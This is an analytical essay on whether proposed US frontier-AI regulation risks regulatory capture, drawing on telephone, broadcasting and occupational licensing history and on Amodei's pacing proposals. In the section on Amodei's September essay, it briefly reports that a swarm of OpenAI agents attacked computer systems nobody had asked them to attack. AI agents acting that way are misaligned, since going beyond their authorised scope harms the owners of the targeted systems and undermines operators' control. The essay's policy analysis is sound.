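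None of the bills overrides stronger state laws, so the federal regulator would not be the only policer. This is new for the FRONTIER Act, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version as setting uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

Outside testers make it harder for a regulator to invent a danger or ignore one, because someone else produces the evidence. But they also bring back the problem Bova and colleagues studied, how to pay testers so that they test thoroughly. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would probably learn more, but the officials judging a model would work for the same government that can block it.

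That bill also creates the power that a self-interested regulator would value most. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and whoever enforces those limits could affect which company leads the field. The 18-month delay restrains the regulator only at the start, and the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. CAISI's history since 2025 suggests that the main danger would be a White House that favoured some companies, more than ambitious staff at CAISI.

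Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework rather than a bill in October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that NIST should write the standards and that no covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them. The standards would be measurable and address listed catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of human control. The framework also covers children, workers and consequential decisions by AI. Those are reasonable concerns, but if one agency had to handle them all, the more common problems might crowd out the catastrophic ones, as they did in the fusion centres.

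Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Companies would certainly find one set of rules easier to follow, but replacing state rules would also prevent states from stepping in if the federal regulator became too weak or too partisan to act.

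The Anthropic cases suggest that the definition of a dangerous model deserves as much attention as the list of powers. Courts can normally review a federal agency's decisions, but they do so against the wording of the statute. If the law let the regulator block any model it judged dangerous, a company would have little basis for challenging a decision. A judge could check the regulator's decision more easily against measurable standards like Cantwell's.

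## Did past licensing regimes protect the firms and professionals already licensed?

The MONITOR Act, a bill before Congress, would require AI companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. American governments have long required similar permission from telephone companies, broadcasters and dentists. Licensing can protect the public from a real hazard while also protecting licence-holders from new competitors. The history of these three industries gives some idea of how much it does each.

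### Stigler's theory and its rival

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, whereas control over entry keeps the gains among the firms already there. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. Voters rarely stop this, because each loses too little from any one rule to bother learning about it.

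"The Theory of Economic Regulation" (Stigler, 1971) reported that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Would-be truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year, yet the number of federally licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

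Stigler's evidence on licensed occupations was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation sooner if it had more members and if more of them worked in big cities. Across 11 occupations, only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust".

The older view is that governments license activities because markets handle some hazards badly. For instance, patients can't easily judge a surgeon, and one radio station can drown out another. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* describes a modern version by the economist Andrei Shleifer, who holds that the twentieth-century growth of regulatory agencies was efficient.

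Stigler's theory is also weak at explaining how regulation begins. Industries have opposed new regulation too often to have initiated all of it (ProMarket, 2021). The theory better explains what happens once a regulator exists.

The same rule can benefit the public and favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the FDA's requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. The requirement may well benefit patients, but large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. But regulation doesn't always favour the largest firms. When the US government divided up oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

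### How AT&T controlled what people attached to their telephones

Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893, and thousands of independent telephone companies soon opened. By 1907, AT&T had less than half the market. Its new president, Theodore Vail, began buying competitors and dropped the company's opposition to regulation. The Justice Department objected to the purchases, and in December 1913 an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, settled the dispute with a letter. In this "Kingsbury Commitment", AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying direct competitors, and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), the president told his attorney general that he found the offer "very gratifying".

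Ajit Pai, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), thought the government had been fooled and called its agreement with AT&T regulatory capture in action (Pai, 2013, *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*). AT&T and the independent telephone companies swapped territories until they no longer competed in the same towns. Independents that connected to AT&T's long-distance network also had to use it wherever they could, which made it very hard for anyone to build a competing one.

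Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, give the agreement more credit, arguing that it slowed the return of monopoly. They also argue that the government itself did much to restore monopoly when it ran the telephone system for a year from 1918 and encouraged companies to merge. Figures from the website History of Computer Communications partly support them. AT&T bought about 136,000 telephone connections from other companies in 1912, but only 19,000 to 35,000 a year from 1913 to 1916. Purchases rose to 132,000 in 1917, before the government takeover, so the agreement may already have been restraining AT&T less. In 1921, Congress let telephone companies merge with official approval, and over the next 13 years federal regulators approved 271 of 274 acquisitions. By 1934, AT&T had 80% of the market.

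The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and gave it authority over which companies could enter or leave the long-distance business. The Act also required companies to file tariffs, which set out their prices and conditions of service, and let companies and customers challenge the FCC in court.

AT&T's tariffs banned customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, traces this ban to private contracts from 1899. Once the FCC accepted a tariff, however, its terms had the force of law. A badly made device could electrocute a repair worker or disrupt other people's calls. But AT&T owned Western Electric, which made nearly all the permitted equipment, so it was policing a market in which it was the main seller.

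The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the user. AT&T warned customers that they could lose their service if they used one. The manufacturer complained to the FCC in 1948, and the FCC ruled for AT&T in 1955. It found that the cup did no physical harm to the network but considered the muffled sound a "public detriment".

The D.C. Circuit's *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956) overturned that decision. The judges observed that the cup affected only the two people on the call, and that a customer could lawfully get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. In a footnote, they raised the wider problem that AT&T could sell a device until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor needed the FCC's permission first. This seemed to them "inherently unfair", especially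 when the FCC took years to decide.

AT&T then changed its tariff as little as it could, and kept its ban on anything that connected electrically. The next challenge came from the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone call to a two-way radio. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) records AT&T's argument that it needed absolute control over every part of the network because it was responsible for it. It said that outside equipment would make it unclear who was to blame for a fault, and that the equipment's makers would resist any network improvement that made their products obsolete.

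This time the FCC disagreed. AT&T could still keep out harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards, but it had not shown that it needed to ban harmless ones.

AT&T's next tariffs let customers connect their own equipment only through a protective device supplied by the telephone company. State regulators mostly sided with AT&T, because its revenue from equipment and long-distance calls helped keep local bills low. According to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*, the regulators studied 1,523 problem cases and concluded in 1973 that customers' own equipment had harmed the service. Five weeks later, the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment and the telephone companies' own.

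In 1975, the FCC decided that any manufacturer's equipment could connect directly if it passed technical tests for four harms: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, faults in its billing machines, and worse service for people who were not on the call. AT&T asked Congress in 1976 to reverse the policy, but failed. State regulators sued, and an appeals court upheld the new system in 1977. All but one of that court's judges had reportedly stepped aside because they owned AT&T shares.

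The rules that replaced the ban came 29 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) credits them with lowering prices and bringing in a large amount of new equipment while protecting the network. The ban had therefore been much broader than was needed to protect the network.

### Who got the airwaves

Radio more obviously needed some authority. Until 1926, the Commerce Department assigned frequencies and generally protected the stations already using them. A court then ruled that the department could not restrict a station's frequency, power or hours, and some 200 new stations started within months, many of them on frequencies already in use. The Supreme Court later wrote, "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to license stations in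 the public interest.

In 1928, the commission's General Order 40 reorganised the whole broadcast band. It reserved 40 of the 90 available channels for a single powerful station each at night, and most of these went to commercial stations. Many other stations had to share a frequency, reduce their power or go silent for part of the day. The historian Robert McChesney, in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), reports that the number of college and university stations fell from 95 in 1927 to less than half that by 1930. Some would have closed anyway for lack of money. But the commission wrote in 1929 that "there is not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought", and it openly preferred stations with something for everyone to what it called propaganda stations, such as those run by unions and religious groups.

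In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), the economist Thomas Hazlett argued that ordinary property law could have ended radio interference. In November 1926, an Illinois court stopped a newcomer from interfering with a *Chicago Tribune* station because the *Tribune* had used the frequency first. Three months later, the Radio Act required every licensee to give up any claim to own its frequency. Hazlett thinks this served both politicians and the large stations, because it gave politicians influence over broadcasters and protected the stations from newcomers. He also notes that the commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which would have made room for more stations.

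In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on capture, David Moss and Jonathan Lackow challenged the claim that the refusal to widen the band showed capture. They found that engineers and listeners also opposed a wider band, partly because existing radios couldn't receive the extra frequencies. Settling disputes through property law might also have been slow, since radio waves cross state lines and each dispute would have needed its own lawsuit. The refusal is therefore poor evidence of capture. The treatment of college and union stations is better evidence that the commission favoured commercial broadcasters, because it could have controlled interference without choosing one kind of station over another.

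In September 1948, the FCC stopped granting new television licences because stations on the same channel were interfering with each other over greater distances than engineers had expected. It planned to pause for months, but the freeze lasted until April 1952. Meanwhile, the number of television sets grew from roughly 1 million to more than 15 million, and the 108 stations that already had permits had the audience to themselves. When licensing resumed, those stations stayed on VHF channels, which every set could receive. Most of the new channels were in the UHF band, and most sets could not receive them.

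The DuMont network proposed putting more VHF stations in the big cities, but the FCC spread them among many towns. DuMont could not find enough VHF stations to carry its programmes and closed a few years later. Stigler saw the allocation as a limit on the industry's influence, because serving small towns did not maximise its revenue. However, the allocation also kept competition low for stations already in the big cities. The FCC's earlier freeze on new station licences had a sound technical reason, but it gave existing stations more than three years without new competitors, whether or not anybody intended that.

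### What licensing does to workers and their customers

About one in five working-age Americans with a job has an occupational licence. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license and others do not. Electricians need a licence in Arizona but not in New Mexico, for example. Using national survey data, the two economists compared wages and employment where an unusually large or small share of workers had licences, after allowing for the general differences between states and between occupations. They estimate that licensing an entire occupation in a state has these effects:

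| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Wages | +15% |
| Hours per worker | +3% |
| Employment in the occupation | −29% |
| Average schooling | +0.4 years |

Kleiner and Soltas conclude from the fall in employment that licensing leaves workers worse off, even though it raises wages. If higher pay made up for the required training, fewer people would avoid the occupation. They estimate that the higher pay covers only about 60% of the cost of that training. Customers value licensed work more highly, but only enough to offset 80% of the price increase. Overall, licensing reduces the occupation's combined value to workers and customers by about 12%, and workers bear about 70% of that loss.

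Many workers support licensing anyway. Kleiner and Soltas suggest this is because new licensing laws often exempt people already in the occupation from the training, an arrangement called grandfathering. Exempt workers can earn the higher wage without paying for training, while people who enter later have to pay for it.

These results apply to occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas extrapolate that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by 50% in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, enough to make it worthwhile. They leave out harm to third parties, such as a passer-by hit by falling bricks. That omission matters a great deal for AI, because most people harmed in an AI catastrophe would probably not be the developer's customers.

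Kleiner and other economists measured quality more directly. In 2000, Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dental care in those states cost more. A 2016 study by Kleiner and three colleagues found that when states let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision, the price of a routine child check-up fell by between 3% and 16%. Infant mortality did not detectably change, which suggests that the old restrictions had helped doctors' incomes more than children's health.

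Midwifery is a stronger case for licensing. Between 1900 and 1940, many American states and cities began to require midwives to have a licence, often with some training in hygiene. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees, 2020) compared places that did so at different times and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. In the 1920s, close to 700 American mothers died for every 100,000 births, so a 7% reduction would have saved nearly 50 of them. The laws saved lives even though the people who pressed for them included doctors, who had a self-interest in restricting midwives because they competed with them for patients.

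### Dentists policing their competitors

North Carolina's dental board consisted of six practising dentists elected by other dentists, one hygienist elected by hygienists, and one member of the public appointed by the governor. Around 2003, beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during this period themselves earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

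The board could have asked a state court to decide whether whitening counted as dentistry. Instead it sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop and warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The cheaper whiteners left the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, then took action against the board for shutting out competitors.

The board replied that it was a state agency, and that federal competition law does not normally apply to states. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board, holding that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates can claim the state's immunity only if the state actively supervises it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that states had given practitioners control of such boards for more than a century,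 and that an agency can be captured regardless of who sits on it. The history of the FCC supports his second point, but the dentists on the board, unlike the FCC's members, sold services in the market they regulated and could raise their own incomes through the letters the board sent.

### Who decided and who could appeal

| | Who made the rules | Who could challenge them | What weakened the protection |
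|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone equipment | AT&T, with the FCC's approval | Competitors and customers, at the FCC and then in court | A court ruling, then public technical standards |
| Broadcasting | Commissioners appointed by the president | Stations and applicants, in federal court | Cable television, once a court had struck down some limits on it |
| North Carolina dentistry | Mostly dentists chosen by dentists | The FTC, under competition law | The Supreme Court's demand for state supervision |

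In all three cases, the pressure for change came from outside the licensing body. The FCC became a reformer in the Carterfone case only after a court had overruled it on the Hush-A-Phone. It also protected broadcasters from cable television for years, until the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1977 against its limits on showing films and sports on pay channels.

A right of appeal helped most when the challenger had the resources to wait for a ruling. General Electric went to court after General Order 40 cut the hours of its New York station, and won in 1929. A college station with a tiny budget was in a much worse position. The maker of the Hush-A-Phone won after eight years, but by then some of its distributors had stopped selling the device.

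The congressional bills on frontier AI avoid the dental board's worst feature, since government officials would decide which models to block. But those officials would still need the developers' knowledge. The FCC had the same problem in the 1970s, when few outsiders understood the telephone network, and it based its first technical standards largely on the telephone companies' own. An AI regulator that borrowed its tests from the leading developers might get tests that suited their models and budgets.

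The MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release could also reproduce the problem described in the D.C. Circuit's footnote. The requirement would be fairer than AT&T's arrangement if leading companies also had to wait for approval of their new models. But they could keep earning money from their existing models while they waited, whereas a new company might have nothing to sell. A deadline for decisions would reduce this advantage, while an exemption for models already on the market would increase it, much as grandfathering favors established workers.

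Senator Cantwell's proposal for measurable standards is closer to the telephone rules of 1975, which specified exactly what a newcomer had to prove. Such standards will be harder to write for AI, because it is harder to test whether a model might escape human control than whether a telephone gives someone a shock.

The three bills would leave stronger state laws in force, but having more regulators does not necessarily increase competition. In the telephone dispute, state regulators fought to keep AT&T's restrictions after the federal regulator had abandoned them.

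## Are leading AI companies shaping regulation to protect their own position?

Some critics think the leading AI companies are using safety concerns to keep out competitors, much as AT&T did with telephone equipment. In 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US government to require tests of advanced models and block dangerous ones, and the heads of several rival companies backed at least part of his proposal.

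A company can gain from regulation by supporting strict rules that it can afford to follow and newcomers can't, as Stigler would expect, or by lobbying to keep the rules too weak to constrain it. Most accusations of capture in AI are about strict rules, but experts tend to worry more about weak ones.

### What researchers have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Most of the experts worked at universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered for AI. Agenda-setting (steering officials towards some problems and away from others) came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research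 in 10, and control of the information that reaches officials in nine.

Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US policy. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Some pointed to the EU's AI Act, where companies had pressed for a broad open-source exemption and for a higher compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

Seventeen interviews is a small sample, and people who have just read a list of mechanisms are likely to name the ones on it. The experts also suggested 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews. So they would have had trouble agreeing on what the public interest is, which Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture depends on.

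In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, drawn from earlier research and news reports. They then found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and to get around existing laws. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest.

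Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it occurs. A count of news articles partly reflects what reporters choose to cover. Some of the instances also would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, since a company can break copyright law without influencing a regulator.

One of their examples comes closer to showing capture. Drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models worked with the industry, and according to Birhane and colleagues, they diluted the code at each stage until its human-rights protections were optional. This example identifies a rule and the direction in which it changed, but calling it capture would also require evidence about who asked for the change and what would have happened otherwise.

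The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are susceptible to capture, as rules for other new technologies have been. He gives a reason to expect capture but does not measure how much of it has occurred.

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to tell whether companies' influence on regulation harms the public. The 2024 bill would have required safety plans for the most expensive AI models. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed oversight office and to narrow the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and they largely did. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the amended bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies' influence is easy to document, and it pushed towards weaker rules. But people outside the industry also disliked the bill, and nobody can yet say which harms it would have prevented.

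### What the companies spend

American companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. For 2025, both reported roughly $3 million, and Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, reported about $26 million. These filings don't cover lobbying in the states or grants to think tanks, and they list the bills a company lobbied on but not what it asked for.

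Election spending is larger, and the companies are not all on the same side. Leading the Future, a political group funded mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It favours replacing state rules with light federal ones. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. It would therefore be misleading to attribute any regulatory capture to "the AI industry" as a whole, since AI companies agree far less about what they want than airlines did before 1938 or dentists did in North Carolina.

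### What Amodei proposed

Amodei set out his plans in three essays, and the later ones ask for much more than the first.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Outside testing of models above a compute threshold | A slower pace, agreed first among democracies and then more widely | A law that includes audits, risk assessments and a "speed limit" |
| Who enforces it | The government, which could block a model's release | Companies, with government support | The government, which could block training or release |
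| What Anthropic offered to do itself | Spend money promoting the plan | Admit embedded outside evaluators | Start following parts of the plan voluntarily |

The June plan, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is the most detailed. It compares AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly. A government agency or licensed private organisations would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of those dangers.

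By September, Amodei wanted the whole field to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed principles for a law. The newest is a speed limit, which VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* as a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to develop the next one. They also report that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the September essay within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its general direction. When the November essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their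 own call for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan regulatory capture. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while companies making many small custom models can't. Sacks is a venture capitalist by background, so he is not a neutral judge of rules that might burden startups. Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that people who allege capture in AI often have their own interests.

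Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, has no such stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but says Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was leading the AI race at the time. They would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already had. Karpf also thinks Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. That charge fits the September plan for companies to coordinate, but not the June and November plans, under which a government could stop Anthropic from releasing its products. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

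Amodei responds to such worries by arguing that regulation can also limit whoever holds the power. In the June essay he wrote that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI and that both need checks. He therefore proposes a short list of dangers, protections against political favouritism, and the option of several private testers instead of one agency. These are sensible limits on a government, and it is easy to see why he wants them after the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic, but they don't address Sacks's complaint about costs.

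So far the companies have not got the law they asked for. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the president and Congress were in no hurry to act. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that officials increasingly saw AI leaders as a political liability. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November essay met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. This lack of success suggests that the companies have not captured Washington.

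But the alternative may suit the leading companies. On 29 September, they signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would police themselves. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what capture of AI policy might look like, one answer was a government that settled for self-regulation.

### Permission to slow down together

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei said coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, quoting both men and alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI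 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that such an agreement could harm paying subscribers.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to entry, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

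At an event described in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official was more cautious, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about any safety collaboration before deciding whether it was a problem.

The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court struck down the ban, reasoning that Congress can decide that competition is dangerous but competitors can't.

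One antitrust expert cited this case in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of experts about AI. Most of those quoted opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that the Justice Department could review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it would sue. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves the companies more room to cooperate on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests.

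The suspicion is reasonable even if every company is sincere, because a joint delay would let each one earn money from its current models for longer and postpone the cost of training new ones. The FCC's freeze on new television licences likewise benefited existing stations, whatever its purpose.

A legal limit on pace avoids most of this problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need to make a deal with one another. Amodei's November plan is better than his September one in this respect, because it relies more on legislation. Companies could still lobby over where the limit is set, but they would have to do it in front of Congress and their competitors.

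### Do strict rules help the biggest companies?

Economists have tested something close to Sacks's argument on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for jobs such as advertising and counting visitors. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the largest ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%.

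Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where regulators were paying the most attention. Peukert and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022). Nearly every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share.

The effect on new products may have been larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. None of these studies was designed to measure how much privacy people gained, so they can't show whether the law was worth having.

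Large technology companies lobbied hard against the GDPR, and some of them gained market share from it anyway. Rising market concentration after an AI law would therefore be poor evidence that the leading developers had captured it. The GDPR also gives small companies few exemptions, while the main proposals for frontier AI exempt most developers. Sacks's argument depends largely on how well those exemptions work.

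### Who would be exempt

A strict rule can be expensive for small companies even if its supporters aren't acting out of self-interest. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. A law can reduce this difference by exempting small developers, paying for required tests from public funds, or charging fees that rise with revenue. A leading company that supports strict rules mainly for safety should have little objection to any of these.

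Amodei's June plan would exempt any model trained with less than a certain amount of compute. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, as in California's SB 53, a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to reach it. At $2 an hour, training would cost roughly $140 million, so a $5 million test would add less than 4%. A startup that adapts a small model for an insurance company would be far below the threshold.

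Sacks has a better case if the startup adapts a very large model that somebody else trained. Legislators then have to decide whether the original training counts towards the threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. An American law without a similar rule could impose a frontier developer's duties on thousands of small companies.

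Computing also gets cheaper. If its price halves, a fixed threshold starts to cover projects that cost $70 million. Companies can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a threshold for training compute doesn't count this.

Partly for such reasons, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate large developers rather than individual models. The threshold could be, for example, $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. A company above it would have duties covering all its risky activities, including how it uses models it never releases and how well it protects them from theft. Startups and universities would have no such duties, however they used AI.

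This would remove most of Sacks's objection and place the costs on the companies asking for regulation. But a small company might one day build something dangerous for much less than $1 billion, so some rules for individual models would probably still be necessary. A regulator that deals with only five or six companies for years may also come to share their views.

SB 53 combines the two approaches by applying its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would be exempt from those duties.

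### What happens to open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a safety rule and a self-serving one can look identical. Amodei wants a government to be able to reverse a model's release if it proves dangerous. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Safety advocates have long worried about this, as VandeHei and Allen note. But open-weight models are also the cheapest alternative to what Anthropic and OpenAI sell, so restricting them could also protect those companies from competition.

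Exempting open-weight models would not be neutral either. The companies that pressed for a broad open-source exemption from the EU's AI Act had something to gain from it, just as their rivals might gain from a ban. One way to tell a safety rule from a self-serving one is to ask whether any open-weight model could comply with it. A rule about biological weapons need not restrict a model that is too weak to help anyone make one, even after users have removed its safeguards. A law that required every developer to monitor all its users would shut out that model anyway, and would deserve suspicion.

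### Whether the proposer goes first

Anthropic has accepted some of the restrictions it advocates. It began working with embedded evaluators after the September essay, and VandeHei and Allen report that it delayed training its next model by six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, adds that the company already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit. That delay is a real disadvantage in a race this fast, though the wait Anthropic wants written into law is four to six times as long.

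Adopting a precaution before rivals do is weaker evidence of good faith than it seems, because a company that has already paid for the precaution gains when the law makes its rivals pay too. If every developer has to wait equally long, the companies stay in the same order, which benefits the leader. A limit on the pace of development that applied only to the most capable models would disadvantage the leader more, because companies behind it could use the time to catch up.

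A company's support for a rule is more telling when the rule would hurt it more than its rivals. Jake Gold, a software engineer, proposed such a rule in *An open letter to Dario* (2026), which asked Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Anyone could then run Anthropic's best model without paying Anthropic, so companies would have much less reason to race. But a company that fears misuse has an honest reason to refuse, because publishing the weights would also let people remove the safeguards.

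Amodei's position on state laws and lawsuits is a better test. An established company that wanted protection would normally ask Congress for a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits as long as it complies. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei mostly rejects both. He argues that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a developer that has obeyed every rule should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Anthropic would be an obvious company to sue because it has a great deal of money and a widely used product.

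## Whose interests do leading AI companies serve when they set rules for their users?

AI companies police their own customers while Congress debates what the companies may do. Most people use the best models over the internet, on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut off anyone who breaks its rules. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) treats corporations as private governors alongside states, partly because the best models need more computing power, data and talent than most competitors can afford.

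### How a company polices its customers

An AI company's main rulebook is usually called a usage policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) ban weapons development, terrorism and harassment, among other things. To enforce such rules, a company needs to know who its customers are. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use Claude.

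The companies also monitor their customers. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google stores prompts from paying customers and the model's answers for a limited time to detect violations, and it may review applications that loosen the safety settings. A company that finds a violation can suspend the account. If a model seems too dangerous to rely on monitoring and suspensions, the company may release it in stages, starting with a few trusted users.

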